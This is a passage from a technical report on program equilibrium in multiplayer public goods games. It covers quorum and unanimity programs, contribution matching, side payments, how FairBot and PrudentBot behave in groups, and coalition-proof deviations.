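Granovetter's crowd builds up from people who will act alone, so it can stall if too few people have low thresholds. Proof-based programs start from universal cooperation and lose members, beginning with anyone whose threshold is too high. Suppose five people will act only if at least 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 others do, respectively. In a crowd, they join one after another until all five are acting. If the second person needs two others instead of one, the first acts alone and nobody follows. The same change makes no difference to proof-based programs, because each player would still have four others if everyone cooperated, and nobody needs more than four.

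Schelling's critical mass models, from about the same time, can also have several equilibria, according to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*.

### Who gets to free-ride

In the running example, five programs that each require three other cooperators all cooperate, but they are not in equilibrium. If one player switches to defection, each of the other four still has three other cooperators and continues to cooperate. The defector's payoff rises from 5 to 6, while each cooperator's payoff falls to 4.

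The new arrangement of four quorum programs and one unconditional defector is an equilibrium. If a second player defects, the remaining three quorum programs each have only two others, so they stop cooperating, and the second defector's payoff falls from 4 to 2. The original defector has no reason to switch either, since she would get only 5 by cooperating. A group of quorum programs is stable against a single defection if losing one member would leave too few for the rest to keep cooperating.

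*The Conditional Contribution Mechanism for the Provision of Public Goods* (Reischmann, 2015) proposed the closest published game. Each player states the smallest total number of contributors, including herself, at which she is willing to contribute. A central mechanism then selects the largest number of contributors that satisfies all the statements. Proof-based quorum programs reach the same choice without a central mechanism to impose it. Reischmann shows that an outcome can be an equilibrium exactly when no player would prefer that nobody contributed. In his examples with five players, some of these outcomes have one or two permanent free riders.

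Full cooperation can last even if only some members are strict. In one of Reischmann's examples, three players insist on unanimity and the other two contribute unconditionally. In the running example, this arrangement gives everyone 5. If an unconditional cooperator defects, the three strict players stop contributing too, and the defector gets 3. If a strict player defects, only the two unconditional cooperators still contribute, and the defector gets 4.

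Leniency can lower a player's payoff when there is already a free rider. Reischmann considers a group where one player never contributes, two contribute only if at least three others do, and two contribute only if at least two others do. All four conditional players contribute, and none can leave without ending cooperation. But if one of the stricter players lowers her requirement to two, the other can stop contributing and the remaining three will continue. In the running example, the new free rider's payoff rises from 4 to 5, while the payoff of each remaining cooperator drops to 3. A player can protect herself against this by keeping her requirement at the current number of other contributors.

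Reischmann and Oechssler (2018), in *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings*, call such statements unexploitable. They prove that if players adjust their statements over repeated rounds and choose unexploitable ones, every stable outcome is Pareto efficient, meaning no other outcome would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. In their laboratory experiment, the stable outcomes matched this prediction, and contributions were significantly higher than when people simply chose whether to contribute. But a Pareto efficient outcome can still include free riders. In Reischmann's five-player example, outcomes with three, four or five contributors are all efficient, because a free rider would lose by contributing.

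In a one-shot program game, players can't adjust over time, and each would like to be the only one who defects. Suppose five players choose simultaneously between unconditional defection and a program that cooperates only if at least three others choose it too. In one equilibrium, each player chooses unconditional defection with probability 1/9. About 10% of the time, two or more players do so, and everyone gets 2.

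A more sophisticated free rider could submit a program that cooperates only if it proves that exactly three others do. Against four ordinary quorum programs, it defects and earns 6. If an unconditional defector replaces one of those four, it cooperates to complete the quorum and earns 4. But if two players submit this program alongside three ordinary quorum programs, each needs the other to complete the quorum. Both defect, and the quorum is lost.

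### When the game has its own threshold

In threshold public goods games, the payoffs alone can make each contributor decisive. The volunteer's dilemma, a special case in *Threshold games and cooperation on multiplayer graphs* (2016), needs only one contributor, and each player would rather someone else be the one to contribute.

In the earlier example, five players each pay 1 or nothing, and everyone receives 2 if at least three pay. If exactly three players pay, none of them gains by stopping, even without a threat of punishment. The only additional protection from a program that pays only if two others do is against paying for a project that fails.

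The running example has no such threshold, but the quorum programs create one. When exactly four players use programs that need three others, each player is decisive because the other three will stop cooperating if she does. Reischmann compares his mechanism, in which the players' own statements determine the threshold, with older ones in which a designer sets it and may set it badly because he lacks information about people's preferences.

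Free riding also affects the remaining contributors differently in the two games. If two of five payers in the threshold game stop, the project still goes ahead and the other three still get 1 each. If two of five cooperators in the running example defect and the rest continue, the remaining three cooperators' payoffs drop from 5 to 3 each.

### Faults leave room for free riders

Unanimity becomes unreliable as groups grow. If each of 20 programs independently fails 2% of the time, all 20 work only about 67% of the time, but at least 18 work about 99% of the time. A quorum program that needs 17 others can therefore keep the group cooperating through almost all failures.

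But a program that only counts cooperators treats a crash the same as deliberate defection, so a group that can tolerate a given number of crashes can also be exploited by that many free riders if no program crashes. For example, if each program requires 17 other cooperators and none ever crashes, two players can defect, either one at a time or together, while the other 18 continue to cooperate.

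The risk that a program fails makes free riding less attractive, because a free rider uses up one of the defections the quorum allows and leaves the group more vulnerable to failures. The following payoffs are original calculations for the running example with 20 players, and assume that a failed program defects and that the others respond to its actual behaviour.

| Others needed | Failures tolerated | Chance that cooperation survives | Average payoff if all use the program | Payoff to one player who always defects instead |
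|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0 | 67% | 14.0 | 2.0 |
| 18 | 1 | 94% | 18.7 | 14.9 |
| 17 | 2 | 99% | 19.5 | 19.7 |

With one spare place, a player who switches to permanent defection earns less than the others did before she switched. She uses up the spare place, so cooperation ends if any of the other 19 programs fails, and at least one fails about 32% of the time. With two spare places, one player gains slightly by defecting. A second player wouldn't also defect, because doing so would lower his payoff from about 17.8 to 14.5.

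A little slack therefore appears safe only against players who defect unconditionally. A program that can check whether the others are working can defect when they all are and cooperate when one has failed. With one spare place, that program earns about 19.3, more than the 18.7 from following the rule. To prevent this, the other programs would have to excuse a crash but punish code written to exploit the spare place, which they could not do by counting cooperators alone.

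Published models of conditional cooperation tend to favour strict conditions. For public goods games, Gudmundsson and Hougaard recommend matching the average of the other players' contributions, rounded down. When each player contributes either everything or nothing, this is the unanimity rule, because the average rounds down to zero unless everyone else contributes. They reject rounding up, which would mean contributing if at least one other player did, because players could then profit by contributing less than the others.

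*Conditional strategies and the evolution of cooperation in spatial public goods games* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2012) reaches a similar result by simulating evolution. Players sit on a grid, belong to overlapping groups of five, and tend to copy more successful neighbours. Some always defect, and the others contribute only if they have enough willing partners in the group, with the required number ranging from zero to four. When contributions bring very low returns, defectors first eliminate every type except the strictest, which requires four willing partners and then eliminates the defectors. Strict players next to defectors stop contributing, so the defectors have nothing to exploit and can't reach the cooperators behind those strict players.

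Szolnoki and Perc estimate that a type that needs j others can survive against defectors if the return to the group is more than 5 − j times the contribution. In the running example with five players, a cooperator gives up 2 and the group receives 5, a return of 2.5 times, which would be enough for types that need three or four others. The estimate is crude, since it gives 5 for unconditional cooperators, while the simulations gave about 3.75. The results also don't occur when everyone mixes freely instead of interacting on a grid.

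Another difference from quorum programs is that Szolnoki and Perc's players count everyone who is willing to cooperate under some condition, including those who end up defecting. In the cascade, the player who needs three others would therefore count the one who needs four, and would cooperate alongside only two others. A stricter rule produced the same winners. However, neither the grid model nor Gudmundsson and Hougaard's includes players who fail to carry out their strategies, and the risk of such failures is the main reason to accept less than unanimity.

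## Programs that match the contributions of others

Quorum programs contribute everything or nothing, but in many public goods problems players choose how much to give. A program can then match a small contribution with a small one. Its reaction function specifies how much its owner gives for each combination of the others' contributions. Examples are "give as much as the lowest contribution among the others" and "always give 5".

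Reaction functions depend only on what the other players do, so differences in a program's wording don't matter. There are also far fewer reaction functions than programs. In a game with two players and two actions, Gudmundsson and Hougaard count four reaction functions per player, but infinitely many programs.

An outcome fits a set of reaction functions if each player gives what her function prescribes in response to the others. Suppose two players can each give any amount from 0 to 20, and player 1 copies player 2. If player 2 always gives 5, the only outcome that fits is 5 each. If player 2 copies player 1, any equal pair fits. If player 2 gives 20 minus player 1's contribution, the only outcome that fits is 10 each, whereas no outcome fit when both players had to give all or nothing. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one outcome fits if the reaction functions are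 continuous and players can give any amount up to a limit. If a function jumps, there may be no such outcome. For example, none fits if player 1 still copies player 2, but player 2 gives 20 when player 1 gives less than 10 and nothing otherwise.

### How much a contribution must bring in

In one linear public goods game, four players have 20 units each, and everyone receives 0.4 units for each unit in the pot. If they all give everything, each ends with 32, and if nobody gives, each keeps 20.

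A player who gives one unit gets back only 0.4 if the others don't respond. If they respond by adding R units in total, she gets back 0.4 × (1 + R), so she recovers her unit only if R is at least 1.5. The other three players therefore have to add an average of at least half a unit each.

In a four-player game where each unit contributed returns 0.4 to every player, programs that match the lowest contribution make full contribution stable. If everyone gives 20 and one player cuts her contribution by 1, the other three do the same, so she saves 1 but loses 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Matching the average of the others' contributions is just as effective if all three of the other players do it. When player 1 fixes her contribution at c, each of them gives x = (c + 2x)/3, so x = c.

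The two rules lead to different outcomes if player 1 always gives 20 and only players 3 and 4 match. If player 2 gives nothing and the other two match the lowest contribution, they also give nothing, and she ends with 28. If they match the average, they give 10 each and she ends with 36, more than the 32 she would get by contributing fully. Each unit she withholds reduces the matchers' combined contribution by two units under the first rule but only one under the second, which is below the required 1.5. An unconditional contributor can therefore make free riding profitable in a group that matches the average.

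### Zero also fits

When all four players match the lowest contribution, full contribution is consistent with their programs, but so is every other equal contribution, including zero. Sugden (1984), in *Reciprocity*, found the same problem in a theory of moral behaviour. In his theory, people must give at least as much as everyone else in their group, up to the level they would like everyone to give. Even identical people can get stuck giving nothing, although each would contribute if she knew that the others would. If people value the public good differently, those who want the most of it can't get the rest to match them, so the group usually provides too little.

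The outcome then depends on how the programs choose among the possibilities. Suppose they start with contributions of 20, 12, 6 and 2, and repeatedly adjust to one another's previous amounts:

| Rule | What each player ends up giving |
|---|---|
| Match the lowest | 2 |
| Match the average, rounded down | 8 |
| Match the average exactly | 10 |

If they had all started at 20, or all at 0, they would have stayed there under any of these rules.

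If every program matches only 80% of the others' average contribution, the only consistent outcome is the worst one, in which everyone gives zero. This isn't an equilibrium, because player 1 could do better by giving 20 unconditionally. The others would then settle at about 11.4 each, for payoffs of 21.7 to player 1 and 30.3 to each of them. But these programs aren't an equilibrium either, because player 2 could raise her payoff to 33.8 by giving nothing.

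### Which outcomes survive

As before, each player expects the consistent outcome she likes best, and in equilibrium the players must agree on which one that is. Gudmundsson and Hougaard also treat having no consistent outcome as worse than any outcome.

With two players, the equilibrium outcomes are those that give each player at least what she can guarantee herself, as in a folk theorem. Every outcome is possible in equilibrium when there are four or more players. In the public goods game, for example, player 1 could give 20 while the others give nothing. She would be left with 8, although she could guarantee herself 20 in the ordinary game.

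The proof constructs reaction functions for which every other outcome conflicts with at least two players' functions. Player 1 can change only her own function, so she can't make any of those outcomes consistent. If she refuses to give 20, no outcome is consistent with all the functions, which counts as worse than getting 8. The result depends heavily on ranking the lack of a consistent outcome this low. If the players kept their money in that case, she would refuse and end with 20. Gudmundsson and Hougaard call the construction highly artificial and then look for more reasonable functions.

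They call a reaction function safe if it always leaves the player with at least what she could guarantee herself. In the public goods game, matching the average is safe, because if the others give an average of a, she ends with 20 + 0.6a. They then add two further conditions. If the others all follow some common rule, a player should do at least as well with her function as she would by following that rule too. She should also respond in the same way to contributions that affect her payoff in the same way. Among functions that never give less when others give more, only those that match the average, rounded up or down, meet both conditions. Matching the lowest contribution fails the second, because it responds differently to contributions of 10, 10 and 10 than to 0, 10 and 20, though both total 30.

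These numbers support their preference for rounding down. If everyone rounds up, a player can give 18 while the others still give 20, and she ends with 33.2 instead of 32. If the others round down, they also give 18, and she ends with 30.8.

Gudmundsson and Hougaard also prove that rounding down is the most generous safe rule, but only when contributions barely benefit the group, which in this game means a return per unit between 0.25 and about 0.253. At a return of 0.4, a player could safely give up to twice the others' average. If everyone did that, though, one player could stop giving and end with 44, because the others would still give 20 each.

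They simulated the evolution of reaction functions in the same four-player game, but haven't tested the functions on people. Each of 100 runs began with 500 functions that gave nothing. After every batch of 10,000 games, altered copies of the most successful functions replaced the least successful ones. After 15,000 batches per run, the median function closely matched the other players' average contribution, rounded down, when those players gave a lot. It was less regular when they gave less than about 45 in total, which rarely happened late in the runs.

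The simulation supports rounding down over other responses to the total contribution. It doesn't compare rounding down with matching the lowest contribution, because it included only rules based on the total. It also doesn't show that groups would move away from zero contributions on their own, because every game used the highest outcome consistent with the players' programs.

### Matching rates set in advance

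Economists studied matching long before smart contracts. In *Understanding Collective Action*, Guttman (1978) proposed a two-stage game in which players first announce matching rates and then make direct contributions. A player with a rate of 0.5 adds half a unit for every unit that someone else gives directly. Matching contributions don't trigger further matching, which avoids the circularity of reaction functions. In the four-player game, if everyone announces 0.5, each unit of direct giving brings in 1.5 more from the other three players, and the giver just breaks even.

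Guttman predicted efficient provision when the players are identical and have perfect information. *Participation Constraints of Matching Mechanisms* (Liu, 2014) credits Danziger and Schnytzer with extending the result in 1991 to any number of players and more general preferences. Guttman also tested his approach in the laboratory and reports in *Matching behavior and collective action. Some experimental evidence* that people gave more when others gave more, contrary to the standard theory that each person takes the others' contributions as fixed.

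One objection is that players can manipulate the matching rates. *Commitment and Matching Contributions to Public Goods* (Boadway, Song and Tremblay, 2006) analyzes this problem for two countries. If both match at a rate of 0.5, adding a dollar to the public good costs a country 67 cents if it contributes directly, but only 33 cents if it matches the other country's contribution. Each country would rather the other contributed directly, so it raises its own rate to encourage this. At a rate of 1, both ways of giving cost 50 cents, so identical countries have no reason to raise their rates further, and the resulting provision is efficient.

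Boadway and colleagues also describe a less favourable possibility, in which two countries keep raising their matching rates until neither gives anything directly, so there is nothing to match. Both are then worse off than if they couldn't commit to matching. Boadway and colleagues think we can reasonably rule this out, because it requires the countries to expect an unstable outcome.

Efficient matching rates can leave a player worse off than no matching. In Liu's example, two players have incomes of 0.75 and 1, and each player's utility is her private consumption multiplied by the amount of the public good. Efficient matching raises provision from 0.58 to 0.88 and the richer player's utility from 0.340 to 0.438, but lowers the poorer player's from 0.340 to 0.328, so she would do better to stay out. Liu shows that sufficiently small matching rates can make both players better off if both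 were already contributing. Small rates also require less information about preferences and less ambitious promises, which matters if players make matching payments after direct ones and nobody can enforce them.

*Matching as a Cure for Underprovision of Voluntary Public Good Supply* (2011) finds that efficient outcomes in which everyone gives directly are also rare, although outcomes in which some players give only by matching normally avoid underprovision too. When only a few countries match each other's contributions, they may choose negative matching rates, which means they give less when their partners give more. *Potentially Harmful International Cooperation on Global Public Good Provision* finds that this can reduce total provision and harm the countries outside the group.

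### Paying others to contribute

Players can also promise each other money. In the four-player game, contributing a unit costs a player 0.6 after her own return and gives the other three 0.4 each. If each of the others promises her 0.3 per unit, she gains 0.3 by contributing it and they still gain 0.1 each. If all four make this promise, contributing becomes a dominant strategy, so everyone contributing zero, which was an equilibrium with matching, no longer is. When everyone contributes 20, the payments cancel out.

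The difficulty is getting the players to make these promises. If two of the others promise 0.3 each, they cover her entire loss, so the remaining player might prefer to promise nothing.

Promises of payment can also be harmful, as Jackson and Wilkie showed. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) illustrates this with a game in which two drivers each swerve or go straight. The highest total payoff is 3, when player 1 swerves and gets 1 while player 2 goes straight and gets 2. But player 1 can promise to pay player 2 an extra 20 if this happens. To avoid the payment, player 1 always goes straight, so player 2 swerves. Player 1 then gets 2 without paying anything and player 2 gets 0, which lowers the total to 2.

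Geffner and colleagues avoid this by limiting how much each player can promise at a time. Promises accumulate over many rounds, and the players move to the next round only if everyone agrees. In one example, two players start from an equilibrium worth 0 to each. Another outcome is worth 10 to player 1 and −3 to player 2. Player 1 promises player 2 another 1 in each of six rounds, which changes those payoffs to 4 and 3, and both then choose that outcome. If either departs from the plan, they stop and play the original equilibrium. The cap is small enough that no single round of promises can destroy that equilibrium, so the players can still threaten to return to it.

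Geffner and colleagues prove that, for games with any number of players, such promises can achieve the highest possible total payoff. The players can divide it in any way that leaves everyone strictly better off than in the original equilibrium, provided that small changes in payoffs would barely alter that equilibrium. In the public goods game, where the highest total is 128, the players could get 32 each, or one could get 65 and the others 21 each. They suggest a default, such as an equal division of the gains, when there is no explicit agreement.

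### A commons with one heavy extractor

Matching can also restrain players who take from a shared resource, but one player who takes a lot can then push the others to take more. In the earlier three-player commons game, a player who takes x earns x × (12 − X), where X is the total taken, and the best equal agreement is for each player to take 2 and earn 12.

Suppose each program takes whatever amount is best for its owner, up to the average that the others take. If the other two players take 2 each, the third would do best by taking 4, but she can take only 2. The agreement that everyone takes 2 is therefore consistent with the programs, but so is everyone taking any other equal amount from 0 to 3.

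Now suppose player 1 always takes 4. The average rises, so the cap no longer restrains the other two. The result depends on how their programs respond:

| What the other two programs do | Their take | Player 1 earns | Each of the others earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take 2 | 2 | 16 | 8 |
| Take the best amount, up to the average | 2.67 | 10.7 | 7.1 |
| Match the average exactly | 4 | 0 | 0 |

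The capped programs make taking 4 unprofitable, but they don't protect the group from a player who takes more. If player 1 takes 6, the other two do best by taking 2 each. Player 1 still earns 12, as she would under the agreement, but the other two earn only 4 each.

Exact matching is a stronger deterrent, because player 1 effectively chooses the same take for everyone and can't do better than 2. But if she takes 4 because of a fault in her program, exact matching leaves everyone with nothing. This happens in a group of any size if all the others match the average, because they can all do so only by taking as much as she does. Kurzban (2001) describes a similar argument for why people's contributions to public goods decline over time. Those who gave more than average cut back while the others don't, which lowers the average.

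## When three different programs meet

In most of the groups so far, every player used the same kind of program, but programs written by different people will often follow different rules. Two programs may each cooperate with a third and still not cooperate with each other, so cooperation between programs isn't transitive. If each player must choose a single action toward the whole group, one incompatible pair can stop the compatible pairs from cooperating.

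### FairBot, PrudentBot and an unconditional cooperator

Barasz and colleagues describe three two-player programs that show the problem. The first always cooperates. The second is FairBot, the two-player unanimity program, which cooperates with the first. Barasz and colleagues consider this a waste, because FairBot could defect and the first program would still cooperate. The third, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it proves that its opponent cooperates with it and would defect against an unconditional defector. PrudentBot therefore cooperates with FairBot, which meets both conditions, and defects against the unconditional cooperator, which fails the second.

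PrudentBot needs the second test to distinguish FairBot from the unconditional cooperator. If a program provably cooperates with FairBot, FairBot provably cooperates back, just as the unconditional cooperator does. A program that checks only how its opponent acts towards it must therefore treat the two alike.

Barasz and colleagues defend exploiting a trusting partner, which may seem unfair, with the example of someone with a cold deciding whether to stay at home. The virus "cooperates" by not mutating into something more dangerous, but nobody would go out and infect their friends to repay it.

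Suppose the three programs meet in separate two-player games with Howard's payoffs (2 each for mutual cooperation, 3 for a lone defector and 0 for the other player). Both of FairBot's games end in mutual cooperation, but PrudentBot defects against the unconditional cooperator. The unconditional cooperator therefore earns 2 in total, FairBot 4 and PrudentBot 5. If all three had always cooperated, each would have earned 4.

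### One action for the whole group

FairBot's group version is the unanimity program. PrudentBot has no standard group version, so the one used here is original to this report. It cooperates if it proves that all the others cooperate and that each of them would defect if an unconditional defector took PrudentBot's place. Alex Mennen's *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* (2017) extends proof-based programs to any number of players and allows tests of this kind.

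Evaluating the three programs by rank gives the following actions:

| Rank | Unconditional cooperator | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | C | C |
| 1 | C | C | C |
| 2 | C | C | D |
| 3 and later | C | D | D |

PrudentBot defects because the unconditional cooperator would never respond to a defection. FairBot can then no longer prove that everyone else cooperates, so it defects too. (PrudentBot's first defection comes at rank 2, not rank 1, because its second test uses a stronger proof system, which assumes that Peano Arithmetic is consistent.)

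In the running example, the unconditional cooperator gets 1 and the other two get 3 each. Full cooperation would also have given them 3 each, so PrudentBot gains nothing by defecting. In a group of five with one unconditional cooperator, three FairBots and one PrudentBot, the four conditional programs all defect and get 3 each instead of the 5 they would get under full cooperation.

More generally, suppose m of the n players cooperate unconditionally and PrudentBot's defection makes the remaining players defect. PrudentBot then gets m + 2, compared with n under full cooperation. If the group contains at least one FairBot, m is at most n − 2, so PrudentBot can't gain by defecting. It gains only when all the other players cooperate unconditionally.

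The unconditional cooperator's owner can restore cooperation in the group of three by switching to a unanimity program, which raises her payoff from 1 to 3. PrudentBot thus gives players a reason to make their cooperation conditional, but in larger groups it loses cooperation itself by doing so.

PrudentBot's designer could also relax the second test to require only that at least one other player would defect in response. FairBot would then satisfy the test for the whole group, and by Löb's theorem all three programs would cooperate. One retaliator is enough in the running example, but in other games the test would have to require however many are needed to deter defection.

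### Partial lists, punishers and trolls

A program that compares texts can accept a list of different programs instead of only its own copies. Barasz and colleagues point out that cooperation then depends on a set of programs chosen in advance. In a group of three, the lists can also conflict. Suppose program A accepts A and B, program B accepts A, B and C, and program C accepts B and C. In pairs, B cooperates with both A and C. When all three play together, A and C defect because they don't accept each other, while B cooperates because it accepts both. In the running example, B gets 1 and the others get 3 each.

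B's list was safe for pairs because every program on it accepts B. In a larger group, B must also check whether the other members accept each other. If the list has ten programs and repeats are allowed, there are 55 possible combinations for the other two places in a group of three, and 715 for the other four places in a group of five.

Even when programs can choose a separate action towards each player, a third program can stop two others from cooperating. Suppose player 1 always defects, player 2 uses FairBot towards each of the others, and player 3 cooperates only with players who provably cooperate with everyone. Players 2 and 3 would cooperate if player 1 were absent. But player 2 responds to player 1's defection by defecting against her, so player 3 defects against player 2, and player 2 defects back. With Howard's payoffs, players 2 and 3 each get 2 instead of 3.

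Player 3 could avoid this mistake by checking what player 2 would do if an unconditional cooperator replaced player 1. If player 2 used FairBot, she would cooperate with everyone in that case, so player 3 could safely cooperate with her. Mennen mentions allowing programs to consider such replacements, but leaves this out to keep the definition manageable. The result also depends on the replacement chosen. If player 2 used PrudentBot, she would defect against an unconditional cooperator, and player 3 would still reject her. She would pass the check if the replacement were FairBot.

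Some programs punish others for no strategic reason. Duclaux and colleagues study a "troll" that defects only if its opponent's text is that of DUPOC, the version of FairBot with a limited search. It cooperates with every other program, even unconditional defectors. They simulated populations in which programs meet in pairs and the more successful ones spread. With eight kinds of program, all 1,000 populations reached full cooperation. After they added this troll and a similar one aimed at CUPOD, 97.5% of populations did. The first troll gives unconditional defectors an advantage over DUPOC, which can keep DUPOC from recovering once it is rare.

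### A program that only some members can verify

A player can lose cooperation because one other player can't verify her program, even if another can. For example, player 1's program might always cooperate but be too complicated for player 2's proof search, while player 3's program can verify it by running it.

In a group, player 2's unanimity program therefore defects. If player 3 uses the program that copies one random player, with ε = 0.1, it cooperates immediately 10% of the time, copies player 1's cooperation 45% of the time and copies player 2's defection the other 45%. In the running example, the average payoffs are about 1.55 for player 1, 3.55 for player 2 and 2.45 for player 3. Player 2 would get only 3 if her program could verify player 1's, so she has no incentive to improve her program's search.

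A short program can be hard to verify too. Duclaux and colleagues describe a second troll that cooperates unless it proves that its opponent is literally CUPOD. Against DUPOC, its search fails and it cooperates. But DUPOC can cooperate only if it proves, within its limit of k characters, that the troll's equally long search fails. Nobody knows whether a proof that short exists. A simulation-based program could find the answer by running the troll, if it had time to complete the troll's search.

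Timing can cause a similar failure even when searches have no limit. Barasz and colleagues describe WaitFairBot, which defects up to some rank K in the evaluation by rank and responds to its opponent only after that. If K is large, its early defections make it look like an unconditional defector, so every proof-based program of the type they study that defects against unconditional defectors fails to reach mutual cooperation with it.

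### Combining proof and simulation

Programs that use different methods can still cooperate in pairs. In his 2022 note, Oesterheld considers his own simulation-based program and three proof-based ones: FairBot, PrudentBot and a program that cooperates if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Every pair of these four programs cooperates and is in equilibrium if ε is at most 2/3 and PrudentBot's second test isn't too strict. The program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself isn't compatible with any of them.

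FairBot and the simulation-based program cooperate with each other. If FairBot can prove that the simulation-based program cooperates, then FairBot cooperates. The simulation-based program then cooperates too, because it either cooperates immediately or copies FairBot. A proof that the simulation-based program cooperates would therefore make it cooperate, so by Löb's theorem it does.

PrudentBot needs an adjustment because the simulation-based program has probability ε of cooperating with an unconditional defector. Oesterheld's version requires only that the opponent defect against an unconditional defector with probability at least θ. The two programs cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε. With ε = 0.1, they cooperate if θ is 0.9 but not if it is 0.95.

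Oesterheld proves these results only for two players. The following extensions to three players are original.

The same argument applies directly to two unanimity programs and one simulation-based program. The simulation-based program cooperates immediately with probability ε. Otherwise, it runs the other two programs and cooperates if both of them do. If there is a proof that everyone cooperates, both unanimity programs cooperate, and so does the simulation-based program. By Löb's theorem, all three cooperate.

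With two simulation-based programs and one unanimity program, the simulations also end with probability 1. Each simulation-based program simulates the other two programs, but the unanimity program doesn't simulate any others, so the simulations form a chain instead of a tree. In the running example, no player gains by defecting if ε is at most 1/2 and the unanimity program requires the others to cooperate with probability 1.

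But the unanimity program must then prove that the chain ends with probability 1. Oesterheld describes such proofs as potentially subtle, and his results for pairs don't need them. A designer could instead have the program require only a proof that each of the others cooperates at least 99% of the time. With ε = 0.1, the chain has fewer than 44 simulations more than 99% of the time, so the proof needs to cover only finitely many steps. The owner of a simulation-based program could exploit this tolerance by having it defect 1% of the time. The unanimity program would still cooperate, and the other simulation-based program would respond to only 90% of the defections, so she would gain slightly.

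If the other two players each copy one random member of the group, then with ε = 0.1 each defects against a permanent defector only about 82% of the time. A PrudentBot that requires 90% would therefore cooperate with either copier alone but defect when it meets both. In general, PrudentBot cooperates with both only if its threshold θ is at most (1 − ε)/(1 + ε), and this limit is lower still in larger groups.

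### Many pairs are already hard

These results assume that proof searches have no length limit. With limited searches, even a pair of different programs can be hard to analyse. Critch and colleagues listed several such pairs as open problems in 2022, and Duclaux and colleagues have settled some of them, including DUPOC against CUPOD.

Another problem was to determine what DUPOC does against the program from the refuted example, which defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Duclaux and colleagues show that, with a high enough search limit, this program defects against every opponent, not just an unconditional cooperator, so both programs defect when they meet.

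The outcome is harder to determine when CUPOD plays against the program that looks for a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Critch and colleagues ruled out only the outcome in which CUPOD exploits its opponent. Duclaux and colleagues reduce the question of which of the other three outcomes occurs to two open questions about proof length.

Critch and colleagues also asked whether a version of PrudentBot with a limited search exists. Duclaux and colleagues construct one, but they can't determine whether it cooperates with DUPOC or even with its own copy. To cooperate with DUPOC, it must prove that DUPOC defects against an unconditional defector, and DUPOC does so only because its search for a proof fails. The original PrudentBot could use a stronger proof system for this, but a stronger system doesn't remove the limit on proof length. The limited PrudentBot cooperates with both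 DUPOC and its copy if the necessary proof fits within that limit, and defects against both otherwise. In the group of three, FairBot and the unconditional cooperator are therefore the only pair certain to cooperate when the search limit is high enough.

Duclaux and colleagues' results also show that when two pairs in a group of three programs cooperate, the third pair often doesn't. Their main set of eight programs contains 56 possible groups of three different programs. Based on the pairwise outcomes, at least two pairs cooperate in 12 of these groups, but all three pairs cooperate in only two. These figures assume that the proofs needed in the unresolved cases don't fit. If they do fit, at least two pairs cooperate in 19 groups, and all three still cooperate in only two. Duclaux and colleagues chose the programs by hand, and some are deliberately odd, so these figures don't estimate how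 often real programs would clash.

### Agreeing on whom to accept

The players could avoid some of these failures by agreeing on a common standard for acceptable programs. Critch and colleagues describe one called G-fairness. Roughly, a program is G-fair if it always cooperates with programs whose cooperation is easy to verify. DUPOC cooperates with every G-fair program if its search limit is high enough. FairBot and the unconditional cooperator are G-fair, but PrudentBot isn't, because it defects against some programs whose cooperation is easy to verify.

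A different standard could exclude the unconditional cooperator instead. Barasz and colleagues suggest studying a program that cooperates if it proves that its opponent cooperates with it and that nobody can exploit that opponent. FairBot and PrudentBot would pass, but the unconditional cooperator's owner would have to submit a more cautious program. In the running example, either standard could lead to full cooperation. The choice between them depends on whether the players want to protect unconditional cooperators or discourage them. A standard for real programs would also have to specify search limits and how much randomness to tolerate.

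A program can be exploited if it cooperates with every program that a reliable program cooperates with. Barasz and colleagues' JustBot, for example, cooperates with any program that provably cooperates with FairBot. If a program cooperates only when its opponent's text matches FairBot's, JustBot will cooperate with that program, which will defect against JustBot.

Programs that respond to behaviour instead of code avoid failures caused by differences in how code is written, an advantage that Cooper and colleagues emphasise for simulation-based programs. Barasz and colleagues prove that their proof-based programs also treat two programs alike, but only if the two provably act the same. Responding to behaviour doesn't make PrudentBot cooperate with the unconditional cooperator, though, because PrudentBot defects in response to the cooperator's behaviour.

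The group could also split into compatible subgroups. In Duclaux and colleagues' simulations with eight programs, 955 of the 1,000 populations ended with the same three: the unconditional cooperator, DUPOC and a program called TitForTatBot. Any two of these cooperate with each other. But the programs played separate two-player games, where incompatible programs can disappear without disrupting the others.

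In a public goods game, a subgroup's contributions also benefit outsiders. If FairBot in the group of three required only one other cooperator, it would cooperate with the unconditional cooperator. Those two would get 2 each and PrudentBot would get 4, so FairBot's owner would get 1 less than if FairBot defected.

Subgroups are more useful if each can keep its public good to itself. Suppose that, of six players, two use the unconditional cooperator, two use FairBot and two use PrudentBot. In a single group, only the unconditional cooperators cooperate. They get 2 each and the other four players get 4 each. If the FairBots and unconditional cooperators form their own group, all four cooperate and get 4 each, while the remaining pair of PrudentBots get 2 each. The unconditional cooperators gain from the split and the PrudentBots lose, but the FairBots, which are compatible with both, get 4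 either way.

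## When several players deviate together

A program equilibrium protects an agreement only against a player who changes her program alone. But players who can discuss and settle on a program in advance can also discuss abandoning it, and several might switch at once.

### Two stricter tests

Strong equilibrium, which Robert Aumann proposed in 1959, is the stricter of the two standard tests. A strategy profile passes if no group of players, from one player to all of them, can deviate in a way that makes every member better off.

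Few games have a strong equilibrium. In the running example without programs, universal defection is the only Nash equilibrium, but it isn't strong, because three players who switch to cooperation together get 3 each instead of 2. Each of the three could then gain 1 by defecting, so their agreement to cooperate is unlikely to hold. Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston allowed for this in 1987 with a weaker test that counts only self-enforcing deviations. A deviation is self-enforcing if no smaller group within the deviating group has a further self-enforcing deviation that makes all its members better off. Any deviation by a single player counts as self-enforcing. An agreement is a coalition-proof equilibrium if no group has a self-enforcing deviation that makes all its members better off.

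*Coalition-Proof Equilibrium* (Moreno and Wooders, 1996) shows that if repeatedly removing dominated actions leaves only one outcome, that outcome is coalition-proof. Universal defection in the running example without programs is therefore coalition-proof, although it fails the stronger test.

A program equilibrium can fail both. For example, Tennenholtz's program punishes only the lower-numbered player when two texts differ, which may not deter the two players from switching together.

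### Full cooperation with unanimity programs

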